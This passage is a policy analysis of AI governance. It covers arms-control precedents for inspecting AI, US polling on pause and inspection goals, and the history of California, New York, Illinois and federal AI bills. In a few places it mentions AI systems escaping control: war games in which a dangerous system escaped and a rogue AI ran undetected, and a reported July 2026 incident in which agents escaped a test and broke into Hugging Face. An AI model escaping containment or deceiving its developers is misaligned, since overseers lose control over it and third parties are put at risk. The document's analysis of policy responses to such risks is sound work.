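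The Soviet Union instead wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were put in place. It also refused to give up its veto or let foreigners inspect its industry. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Both sides could describe a safe final arrangement, but each wanted the other to take the first risk. The proposed AI agreements partly reflect this lesson. Under Plan A, the two countries would open their sites and limit their companies at the same time. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the first two members of the governing council, so neither could be outvoted at the start. Kokotajlo's domestic-first approach goes further by having the leading country take the first risk.

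The two cases differ in who already has the technology. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946 and would have had to give up trying to build one while the Americans kept theirs. China already has advanced models, so the gap is much smaller. Kokotajlo adds that an atomic bomb rarely endangers its owner, while a misaligned AI system could turn on its developer first. If its leaders believe this, the leading country has a reason to stop that Washington lacked in 1946.

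### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 by 1991. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the destruction and made visits at short notice. Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. At Votkinsk in Russia, Americans could X-ray containers leaving the factory to check that they did not hold banned missiles.

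During the negotiations, Washington demanded the right to inspect anywhere at any time, a demand it had long expected Moscow to refuse. When Soviet negotiators accepted very intrusive checks, American intelligence agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet inspectors could ask to see their own secret sites. In August 1987, Washington softened its demand, and the final treaty limited inspections to listed facilities.

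An American demand to inspect Chinese data centres could have the same result. The demand is easy to make while Beijing is refusing, but if Beijing accepted, American AI laboratories and the Pentagon might become the main opponents. Advocates should therefore be careful about counting China hawks as supporters of inspection just because they complain about Chinese secrecy.

The treaty was also easier to verify because the ban was total. After the deadline, finding a single prohibited missile proved cheating. AI chips would remain legal, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing. The closest equivalent to a total ban is Kokotajlo's crude method of switching off every chip, which is easy to check but far more costly than scrapping one class of missile. Private companies also own most AI data centres and would object to foreigners learning trade secrets as well as military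 secrets.

Even a well-verified treaty can fail. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied. Alexander mentions two other recent examples. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended its participation over the war in Ukraine. The Iran nuclear deal lasted about two years before Trump withdrew in 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. These failures are why Plan A aims to finish its main work within about a decade.

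### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. It can enter into force only if 44 named countries ratify it. Several have not, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. China has signed but not ratified.

The signatories built most of the treaty's monitoring system before ratification was complete. More than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories monitor vibrations and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, giving governments shared evidence of them.

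This is a good precedent for developing AI monitoring before a treaty. Friedman, who thinks Plan A is unrealistic, still recommends researching verification and starting gradually with notifications, crisis hotlines and limited visits to civilian data centres. MIRI's staged version begins similarly. An advocate could therefore work on these first steps with people who reject the final agreement.

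The test-ban monitoring network could grow without a treaty in force because it intrudes so little. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so a station in Japan can detect a test in North Korea. A training run leaves no such signal, and most useful AI monitoring has to happen inside the data center. Even test-ban inspectors can't make on-site visits under the treaty until it enters into force. If an AI treaty stalled in the Senate, the world might have satellite pictures and good monitoring devices but no right to install the devices.

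### Where governments stand

The American government opposes global AI governance. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. That position rules out anything resembling the Baruch Plan, but not necessarily a bilateral deal in which each country regulates its own companies.

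A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, the same share needed to override a veto. A president could make a political agreement without them, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but a successor could abandon it just as easily, and that risk would matter to a company asked to spend years rebuilding its data centres.

Chinese officials speak more warmly about international cooperation. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which would help countries share the technology. According to Friedman, official policy supports AI safety internationally but insists on sovereignty, the right to develop and technological self-reliance. None of this commits China to letting Americans examine a Chinese training run. Kokotajlo suspects that China's leaders do not yet take loss of control very seriously and expect their position to improve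 with time.

The country that is behind in AI has more reason to want a deal, as the AI Futures Project team told its critic. If China fell further behind, it would want a deal more and the United States would want one less, with the reverse if China caught up. A change in the race is therefore unlikely to lead both to negotiate unless each also fears its own AI systems.

The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections, and compliance would be very hard to check.

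Britain is trying to start with principles. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always control AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China. Disclosure and independent checks could become a first stage of inspection, but each country could also satisfy those principles using only its own auditors.

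### When inspection would help or come too late

Inspection would be most valuable if both governments wanted to slow down but each expected the other to cheat. It would also need time to work, so a gradual scenario would suit it best. Governments could then start by inspecting a few civilian sites, correct mistakes and expand the system before the most dangerous models arrived.

In a fast scenario with a warning, international inspection would help only if the inspection equipment were nearly ready. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. In quite a few, the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, usually after a dangerous system had escaped. About four games ended with an international agreement in place while a secret government project and a rogue AI system were both running. The designers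 and many of the players probably share assumptions about AI, so the games are weak evidence of how often this would happen. But they illustrate how inspections could begin successfully and still miss the system that caused the alarm.

Around ten other games started with the two governments already wanting a deal, and these went better on average. In one that failed, governments restricted computing power without checking what companies used it for. Safety researchers made little progress over several years, and then a new administration removed the limits. An inspection system that only counted chips could fail in the same way.

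In a fast scenario without a warning, inspectors would probably still be negotiating access when inspections were needed. Inspection would also be too late if somebody discovered a way to train superintelligence on a small number of chips. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of its plan, one reader proposed stopping researchers from sharing new algorithms and placing Chinese and American experts in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of such a discovery at once, and each could use it in a hidden facility.

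Secrets could leak even if nobody broke the agreement, because an inspector who can recognise a forbidden algorithm can also remember it. Kokotajlo answers partly that Chinese intelligence has probably penetrated the American companies already, so publishing research would give away less than it seems. That might be true of algorithms, but it won't persuade a general whose data centre also runs military software. A better answer would be a device that nobody has built. It would let one country's AI auditors examine the other's records, would report only whether there had been a violation, and would then be destroyed.

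*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would also threaten ordinary users' privacy by giving governments physical access to nearly everything people ask AI systems. The plan's strongest privacy guarantee would cover computing equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide, while up to 100 billion, a million times as many, could run without it. The team replied that the plan would still work with far more private computing. Alexander's blog has also published a rebuttal, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Advocates would be wise to accept the larger private share from the start, since the plan can apparently work without the surveillance, which would otherwise turn chatbot users against it.

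## Opinion polls on the contested goals

Most American voters think AI is developing too fast. Advocates often cite this as support for particular laws, but many pollsters never describe a law to respondents. When one pollster offered a milder alternative to a temporary ban on more powerful AI, support for the ban fell by two-thirds.

### Worry about the pace of AI

In February 2026, 63 percent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, and 71 percent said too quickly. The share was 64 percent in an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, after AI company employees had publicly warned of existential risk (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The warnings don't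 seem to have changed many people's view of the pace, although differences between the questions could hide a small shift.

The parties may have moved apart on the pace of AI. In YouGov's poll for The Economist at the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump had opposed a slowdown, citing China, so some Republicans may have taken their view from him. The two pollsters also used different panels and wording, which could explain part of the change.

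Most Republicans want more AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey of 1,320 adults in which 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 80 percent said this, as did 58 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent of all respondents said the government had done too much.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

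### The four goals by party

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked more specific questions in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording and results. Most questions on individual policies included an argument from each side. The respondents came from opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, whereas AP-NORC and Annenberg use panels designed to represent the population.

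In each pair of figures below, the first is the percentage in favour and the second is the percentage against, or choosing the alternative.

| Goal | Closest question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause readiness | A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems | 88–5 | 86–3 | 83–9 |
| An actual pause | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 73–11 | 60–17 | 56–24 |
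| An actual pause | The same ban, or mandatory safety guardrails | 26–64 | 19–66 | 18–69 |
| Strict liability | — | — | — | — |
| Hardware-enabled verification | — | — | — | — |
| International inspection | Shared safety standards with other countries | 55–28 | 60–16 | 49–33 |
| *For comparison:* better cybersecurity at AI developers | Mandatory protections against foreign theft | 65–19 | 74–9 | 71–12 |

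The survey included only about 340 Republicans, so their figures have a margin of error of roughly seven points.

Neither party's voters oppose an off switch or shared international standards, so the strongest resistance to these goals comes from leaders, donors and companies. But voters in both parties prefer guardrails to a ban. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that none of the possible Democratic presidential candidates it asked about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed pause gave a direct answer. Those candidates may understand their voters, since only 26 percent of Democrats preferred the ban to guardrails.

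The off-switch result is the highest in the table and probably the least informative. Respondents had to agree or disagree that there "should be a guaranteed 'off switch'", without hearing who would control it or what it might cost. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on the survey, acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism. Someone who agreed may have imagined OpenAI shutting down a rogue agent, which is close to what the Lieu–Moran bill requires. Giving an official the power to stop every company's training runs is a much larger step, and this result provides little evidence that voters want it.

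Shared standards are also less intrusive than inspection. A voter could support common rules for testing models and still object to Chinese inspectors in a Texas data centre. Even so, shared standards had the least Republican support of any policy in the table except the ban. According to a chart heading in the institute's report, every oversight measure it tested has more than 65 percent support among Republicans, but the report's results put shared international standards at 49 percent and government-led safety standards at 61.

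The poll question closest to chip verification was about export controls on AI software and hardware. After hearing that the controls might hurt American companies, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported them. That fits the China hawks' enthusiasm for location checks, but the question didn't include chip tracking.

The survey offers only indirect evidence on liability. One option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on the users of AI models and imposed no new rules on their producers. Only 8 percent chose it over mandatory guardrails. Voters evidently don't want developers to escape all responsibility, but the question combined liability with regulation and didn't cover developers who had taken reasonable care, so it can't show whether voters want strict liability.

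### Bigger majorities in other advocacy polls

Several advocacy polls have found much more support for a pause than the 21 percent of all voters who preferred a ban to guardrails. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to its summary, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and 73 percent wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Many respondents must have supported both, which suggests that they did not see a pause and regulation as competing options.

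In a September 2026 poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by the progressive pollster Data for Progress, 68% backed the Sanders–Casar bill (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). A voter who liked the ban but disliked the pause could still have supported the bill. The ban may well be the most popular part. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

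The AI Policy Institute's ban looks just as popular when the alternative is no regulation, winning 63 percent to 17. The ban was worded the same way in both questions, with building more powerful systems "made illegal for the time being" until research had shown them to be safe. The institute interprets the 63 percent mainly as a rejection of unregulated AI, which seems right. Legislators rarely face a choice between a ban and nothing, so the 21 percent from the other question is a better guide to how a pause bill would do against a testing bill.

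However, the guardrails option was attractively worded as a promise to prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. Nobody knows how to guarantee that AI won't evade human control, so an advocate could fairly argue that voters were weighing a real drawback against a promise. Pause readiness is also compatible with guardrails, because a government can require safety tests and prepare for the possibility that a model fails them.

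### Costs, China and counter-arguments

Support can move a long way when a pollster changes the alternative or adds a consideration:

| Proposal and change in the question | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, once guardrails replace no regulation as the alternative | 63% | 21% |
| Ban on new local data centres, after the same change | 57% | 38% |
| New data centre nearby, if it adds $5 a month to energy bills | 37% | 23% |
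| New data centre nearby, if it adds $50 a month | 37% | 12% |
| Developing AI as quickly as possible, after considering the threat of Chinese leadership | 19% | 33% |

The energy figures come from a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support for a local data centre fell by more than a third when it came with a cost of five dollars a month. A pause would also have drawbacks, and opponents would make sure voters heard about them. Delayed medicine might be their most effective example. Of the 13 areas the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about, medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to do good than harm over the next ten years, by 57 percent to 16.

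The China figures come from a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group. Pollsters asked the same people about speed before and after they considered the threat from China. No comparison group skipped the prompt, so repetition could account for some of the 14-point rise. Even after the prompt, two-thirds of respondents did not choose the fastest development. The argument that the US is in a race with China dominates Washington, but it has persuaded far fewer voters than officials. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

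Distrust of China is a bigger problem for an international agreement than for domestic rules. The same 2024 poll found that 74 percent of Americans, including 66 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with a deal limiting AI. Inspections are meant to address this distrust, but advocates would have to explain to people who expect cheating how inspections work.

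Some evidence suggests that such explanations can succeed. In an August 2025 survey, the University of Maryland asked respondents to assess arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Majorities of 60 to 64 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the warning that enemies could gain an upper hand. The arguments in favour convinced 74 to 81 percent, and 74 percent supported the treaty in the end, with no significant difference between the parties. This is more reassuring than a one-sided poll because people still supported the treaty after hearing strong objections. The result may not carry over to rules on AI training, however, because autonomous weapons are easier to picture than a training run and banning them would not require inspections of chatbot companies.

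### Low priority and unsettled loyalties

Voters can hold an opinion without caring whether their representative shares it. In May 2026, 77 percent of voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. A few weeks later, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters, and only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that a quarter of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2 percent therefore expected extinction and also ranked AI in their top two, so most of the 6 percent must have had other concerns about AI, such as jobs.

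Based on those figures, a senator would probably lose few votes by either blocking or supporting a pause bill, though supporting it could lose more if opponents persuaded voters that the bill had downsides.

Many opinions about AI are also loosely held. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a March Ipsos survey in which 66 percent agreed that AI development needed to slow down and 76 percent agreed that people needed to keep up with it. Those views are compatible, but they would lead a legislator toward different policies. Annenberg questioned the same 1,241 people in spring and summer, and the correlations between their spring and summer answers to four AI questions ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another.

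Opinion can change quickly when an issue affects people's own neighbourhoods. Opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's area rose from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's two surveys. Among Republicans it rose from 39 to 54 percent, even though the White House wants more data centres.

Republican voters may not yet know Trump's position on AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Only 42 percent thought Trump's priority was innovation, while 28 percent thought it was safety. When asked how he was handling AI policy, 42 percent had no opinion. Republican support for a bill could therefore fall well below the figures in the party table if Trump campaigned against it. Researchers could measure this risk in an experiment by telling a random half of Republican respondents that Trump opposed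 the bill.

Polls differ on whether Democrats have an advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant one in September. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Voters who distrust both parties may want tougher rules but not want any available politician to enforce them. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28 percent thought the technology industry itself should regulate AI, 24 percent chose Congress, and only 11 percent chose the president. The low support for the president is awkward for a pause law that gives an executive department the power to order a halt.

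### From opinion to law

A measure's popularity does not determine whether it advances. Only 16 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute survey, and 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI, yet this preemption remains a priority for the industry's donors and their allies in Congress. A company that expects to lose money under 50 state laws will pay lobbyists year after year, while few of the voters who oppose preemption will ever mention it to their representatives.

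Officials' own views could matter more to a bill than their voters' views. In surveys of American local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, a majority supported government oversight of AI. Democrats' support was stronger and more consistent, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the surveys. Many officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which briefings could help fix. However, local officials do not vote on federal bills and face less pressure from national donors.

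### How much capital each goal needs

Public support makes it easier to recruit a legislator who is already sympathetic, but it does much less to remove a donor's objection or find time for a vote. In the gain formula, each meeting might therefore raise a popular goal's chance of adoption more than an unpopular one's, but only if the meeting is with someone who worries about voters.

Of the contested goals, chip location checks probably require the least public persuasion. Republicans already strongly support export controls, and hawks can present location tracking as a way to enforce them. Advocates can focus their political efforts on the details of the law.

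A shutdown requirement for individual systems should also be easy to defend to voters of either party, so advocates can concentrate on persuading companies and getting committee time. Broader pause readiness needs more persuasion, and advocates would do better to present it as a guardrail for when a model fails its tests than as a step towards a ban. They would also have to be open about what it allows, because a group that campaigned for an "off switch" and then wrote a bill to halt the whole industry would deserve to lose credibility.

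International inspection looks like the hardest of these goals to win support for. Its supporters have to overcome distrust of China, and fewer than half of Republicans favour even shared standards. A modest national majority would not be enough to get a treaty through the Senate. The Maryland result suggests that patient explanation could help, but explaining a treaty to millions of voters costs far more than explaining it to survey respondents.

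The effort needed to win support for strict liability is the hardest to estimate from these polls. Before committing months of staff time, a group could pay for a survey question that describes a developer who took reasonable care, presents the arguments about victims and innovation, and asks who should bear the loss. If Republicans supported making the developer pay, the group could take that result to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already supports developer liability in principle.

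## The record of ambitious and modest AI bills

Even a popular bill will probably fail, because most attempts to change federal policy do. Advocates should judge a contested goal's chances against that failure rate, which political scientists have measured, and against the record of earlier AI bills.

### How often lobbying changes policy

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, then followed those 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. They found that policy did not change at all on about 60 percent of the issues, even though those years included a change of president and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Where policy did change, it usually changed a lot.

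Money predicted the results poorly. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, and the side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. The side with more senior government officials as allies won roughly three times out of four. Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money is powerless, because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side and existing policy already reflects earlier victories by groups with money. But their results suggest that White House opposition is a bigger obstacle to the four contested goals than the industry's campaign funds.

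On 17 of the 98 issues, only one side was active. Even without opponents, a proposal can fail because Congress never takes it up, which is the main risk for an incident-reporting bill.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains how years without change can end suddenly. He describes three "streams" that mostly run separately: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the national mood. A policy window opens when somebody can join all three. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when a first attempt fails, or when the event that opened it drops out of the news. Specialists usually have to develop their proposals years before a window opens.

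The theory is easy to apply in hindsight, because any bill that passes seems to have had a window. Starting with a crisis and seeing which bills then pass is more informative, and the events of 2026 make this possible. Another comparison is between an ambitious California bill and a modest one from the same legislator.

### What California dropped between 2024 and 2025

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's main frontier AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

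| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Duty to prevent harm | Take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Follow the company's own published safety plan |
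| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of such harm is unreasonable | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop training and every copy the developer controls | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Cloud providers | Check the identity of very large customers and be able to cut them off | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
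| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest fines | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's shutdown requirement was the closest thing to pause readiness in either bill. Before starting a training run, a developer would have needed the ability to stop it, whereas the federal AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 concentrates on systems already in use. But SB 1047 gave no official the power to halt the whole industry. An earlier draft had alarmed open-source developers, so Wiener limited the requirement to copies of a model under the developer's control.

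SB 53 also has weaker fines than SB 1047. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 allowed a fine of $100 million for a first violation that caused or threatened serious harm. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

Some provisions Wiener gave up would have been relevant in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have required a report if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, though a model's deception of its developer can also be reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly argue that SB 53 didn't cover a break-in with no injuries.

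Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 explains only part of the difference in the two bills' outcomes. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, but SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A bigger change was that SB 53 faced less opposition. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi had all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and most other large developers fought it less hard. Many of them already published safety plans, and the new law mainly required them to continue.

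### New York and Illinois

New York went from an ambitious bill to a modest law without a veto. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and lowered the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million, but the law kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created a state office to oversee developers.

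Illinois then restored the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI companies to have these audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Legislators modelled the act on the California and New York laws, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Pritzker presented it as part of a national framework that the states would build because Congress had not.

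This transparency approach now has some support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Did SB 1047 help or hurt?

There is good evidence that the failed bill laid the groundwork for SB 53. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. Legislators and companies had also spent a year arguing over definitions and thresholds, so Wiener did not have to start again. New York's experience also fits this account, since Hochul could offer SB 53 as a ready-made compromise.

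But SB 1047 may also have hardened the opposition. It gave venture investors a cause to organise around, and it encouraged national politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance to see AI safety laws as an attack on a promising industry. The industry network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, then made Bores its biggest target even though the final RAISE Act was modest.

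The treatment of Bores suggests that a modest first bill in California would still have drawn opposition from the industry's donors. Investors who want a single set of national rules have a reason to oppose any state law, even a weak one. Some opponents also softened over time. Newsom signed a second bill within a year, and by September 2026 Cruz was negotiating federal safety rules with a Democrat.

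If Wiener had started with something like SB 53, California might have had a transparency law a year earlier. The delay was a real setback, though a fairly small one if the law would have changed little during that year. Whether SB 1047 made federal preemption more likely matters more, but it is hard to judge because supporters of preemption complained about the whole patchwork of state AI bills. State legislators introduced hundreds of them in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to hiring.

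### The 99–1 vote and the return of preemption

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senators tried to keep the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she then withdrew her support. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

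The opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the vote suggests. Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was certain to lose, and other supporters had no reason to go on record for it by then. Safety advocates also had an easier job than usual, because they were defending existing law, which Baumgartner and colleagues found to be the stronger position, and many Republican governors and state attorneys general were on their side. Winning a vote to keep state laws is therefore poor evidence that the same coalition could pass a new federal law.

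Federal efforts to preempt state AI laws soon resumed. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal framework. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, in exchange, bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

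The 2025 moratorium offered no federal safety rules in return for preempting state laws, so senators who rejected it could accept preemption a year later as part of a larger bargain. This makes state laws valuable to advocates both because companies already have to comply with them and because companies will give something up to replace them.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the September warnings

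New bills quickly followed the Hugging Face attack. On 23 July 2026, the day the AI Kill Switch Act appeared, Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the Frontier Act with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as model descriptions, risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. These would be uniform national standards that increase with the size of the developer. The sponsors had published their draft seven weeks earlier, so the attack may have affected the bill's prospects more than its contents.

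The *Pacing the Frontier* letter followed on 28 July, and the warnings became much blunter in early September. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, partly because people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly expressed similar fears. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

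Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their year-old bill to create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. In a letter to congressional leaders, they argued that the recent attacks had removed any doubt about what rogue agents could do and that industry-led testing was not enough. Obernolte and Trahan also promoted the Frontier Act again, Solender reported.

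The most important negotiations were among Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They discussed a duty of care requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test products. The government could also block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. When *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the plan, nobody had published a text, and the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests.

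SB 1047 had included both a duty of reasonable care and a ban on dangerous releases, and Wiener left both out of SB 53. Two years after the veto of SB 1047, a Republican majority leader was discussing them. This is some evidence that an ambitious proposal can return after a defeat, although the attack and the warnings could have led senators to the same ideas without SB 1047. The duty of care resembles a negligence standard, so the Senate draft was far from strict liability.

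### What the advocates asked for

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders asking for, at minimum, binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models, and a federal law that left states free to go further. The organisations ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signatories included Bores, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

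Kokotajlo and Bourgon both want restrictions that go far beyond this list, but the letter did not ask for a pause, a treaty or a strict liability rule. People with bold long-term aims can evidently support a narrower request when they think a vote might be close. Even the narrower request was contested, because Republicans and the industry wanted preemption in return for federal rules.

A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further. Their bill would ban superintelligence, impose a pause, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. By November, Casar was describing a narrower measure, a ban on AI systems that build better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason.

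The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence appeared too late to have caused the main setbacks in September, because Trump and Johnson had already taken their positions. It might still have made agreement harder in the last week before the recess, but the known disputes over testing and state laws predated it.

### Why Congress did not act

On 16 September, little more than a week after the employees' warnings, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone.

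The president's position was probably the largest obstacle. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX". He also maintained that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he would veto any new rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress should not smother American innovation, and signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the election. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found more lawmakers willing to regulate but no quick way to do it.

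By the end of the month, the Senate talks had stopped. Cruz and Klobuchar said that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz had earlier cancelled a committee vote due before the August recess because he preferred to work on child safety. He now expected any vote to come in the "lame duck" session between the election and January. The only AI measure that looked able to pass before the election concerned household electricity costs, and News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called it relatively toothless.

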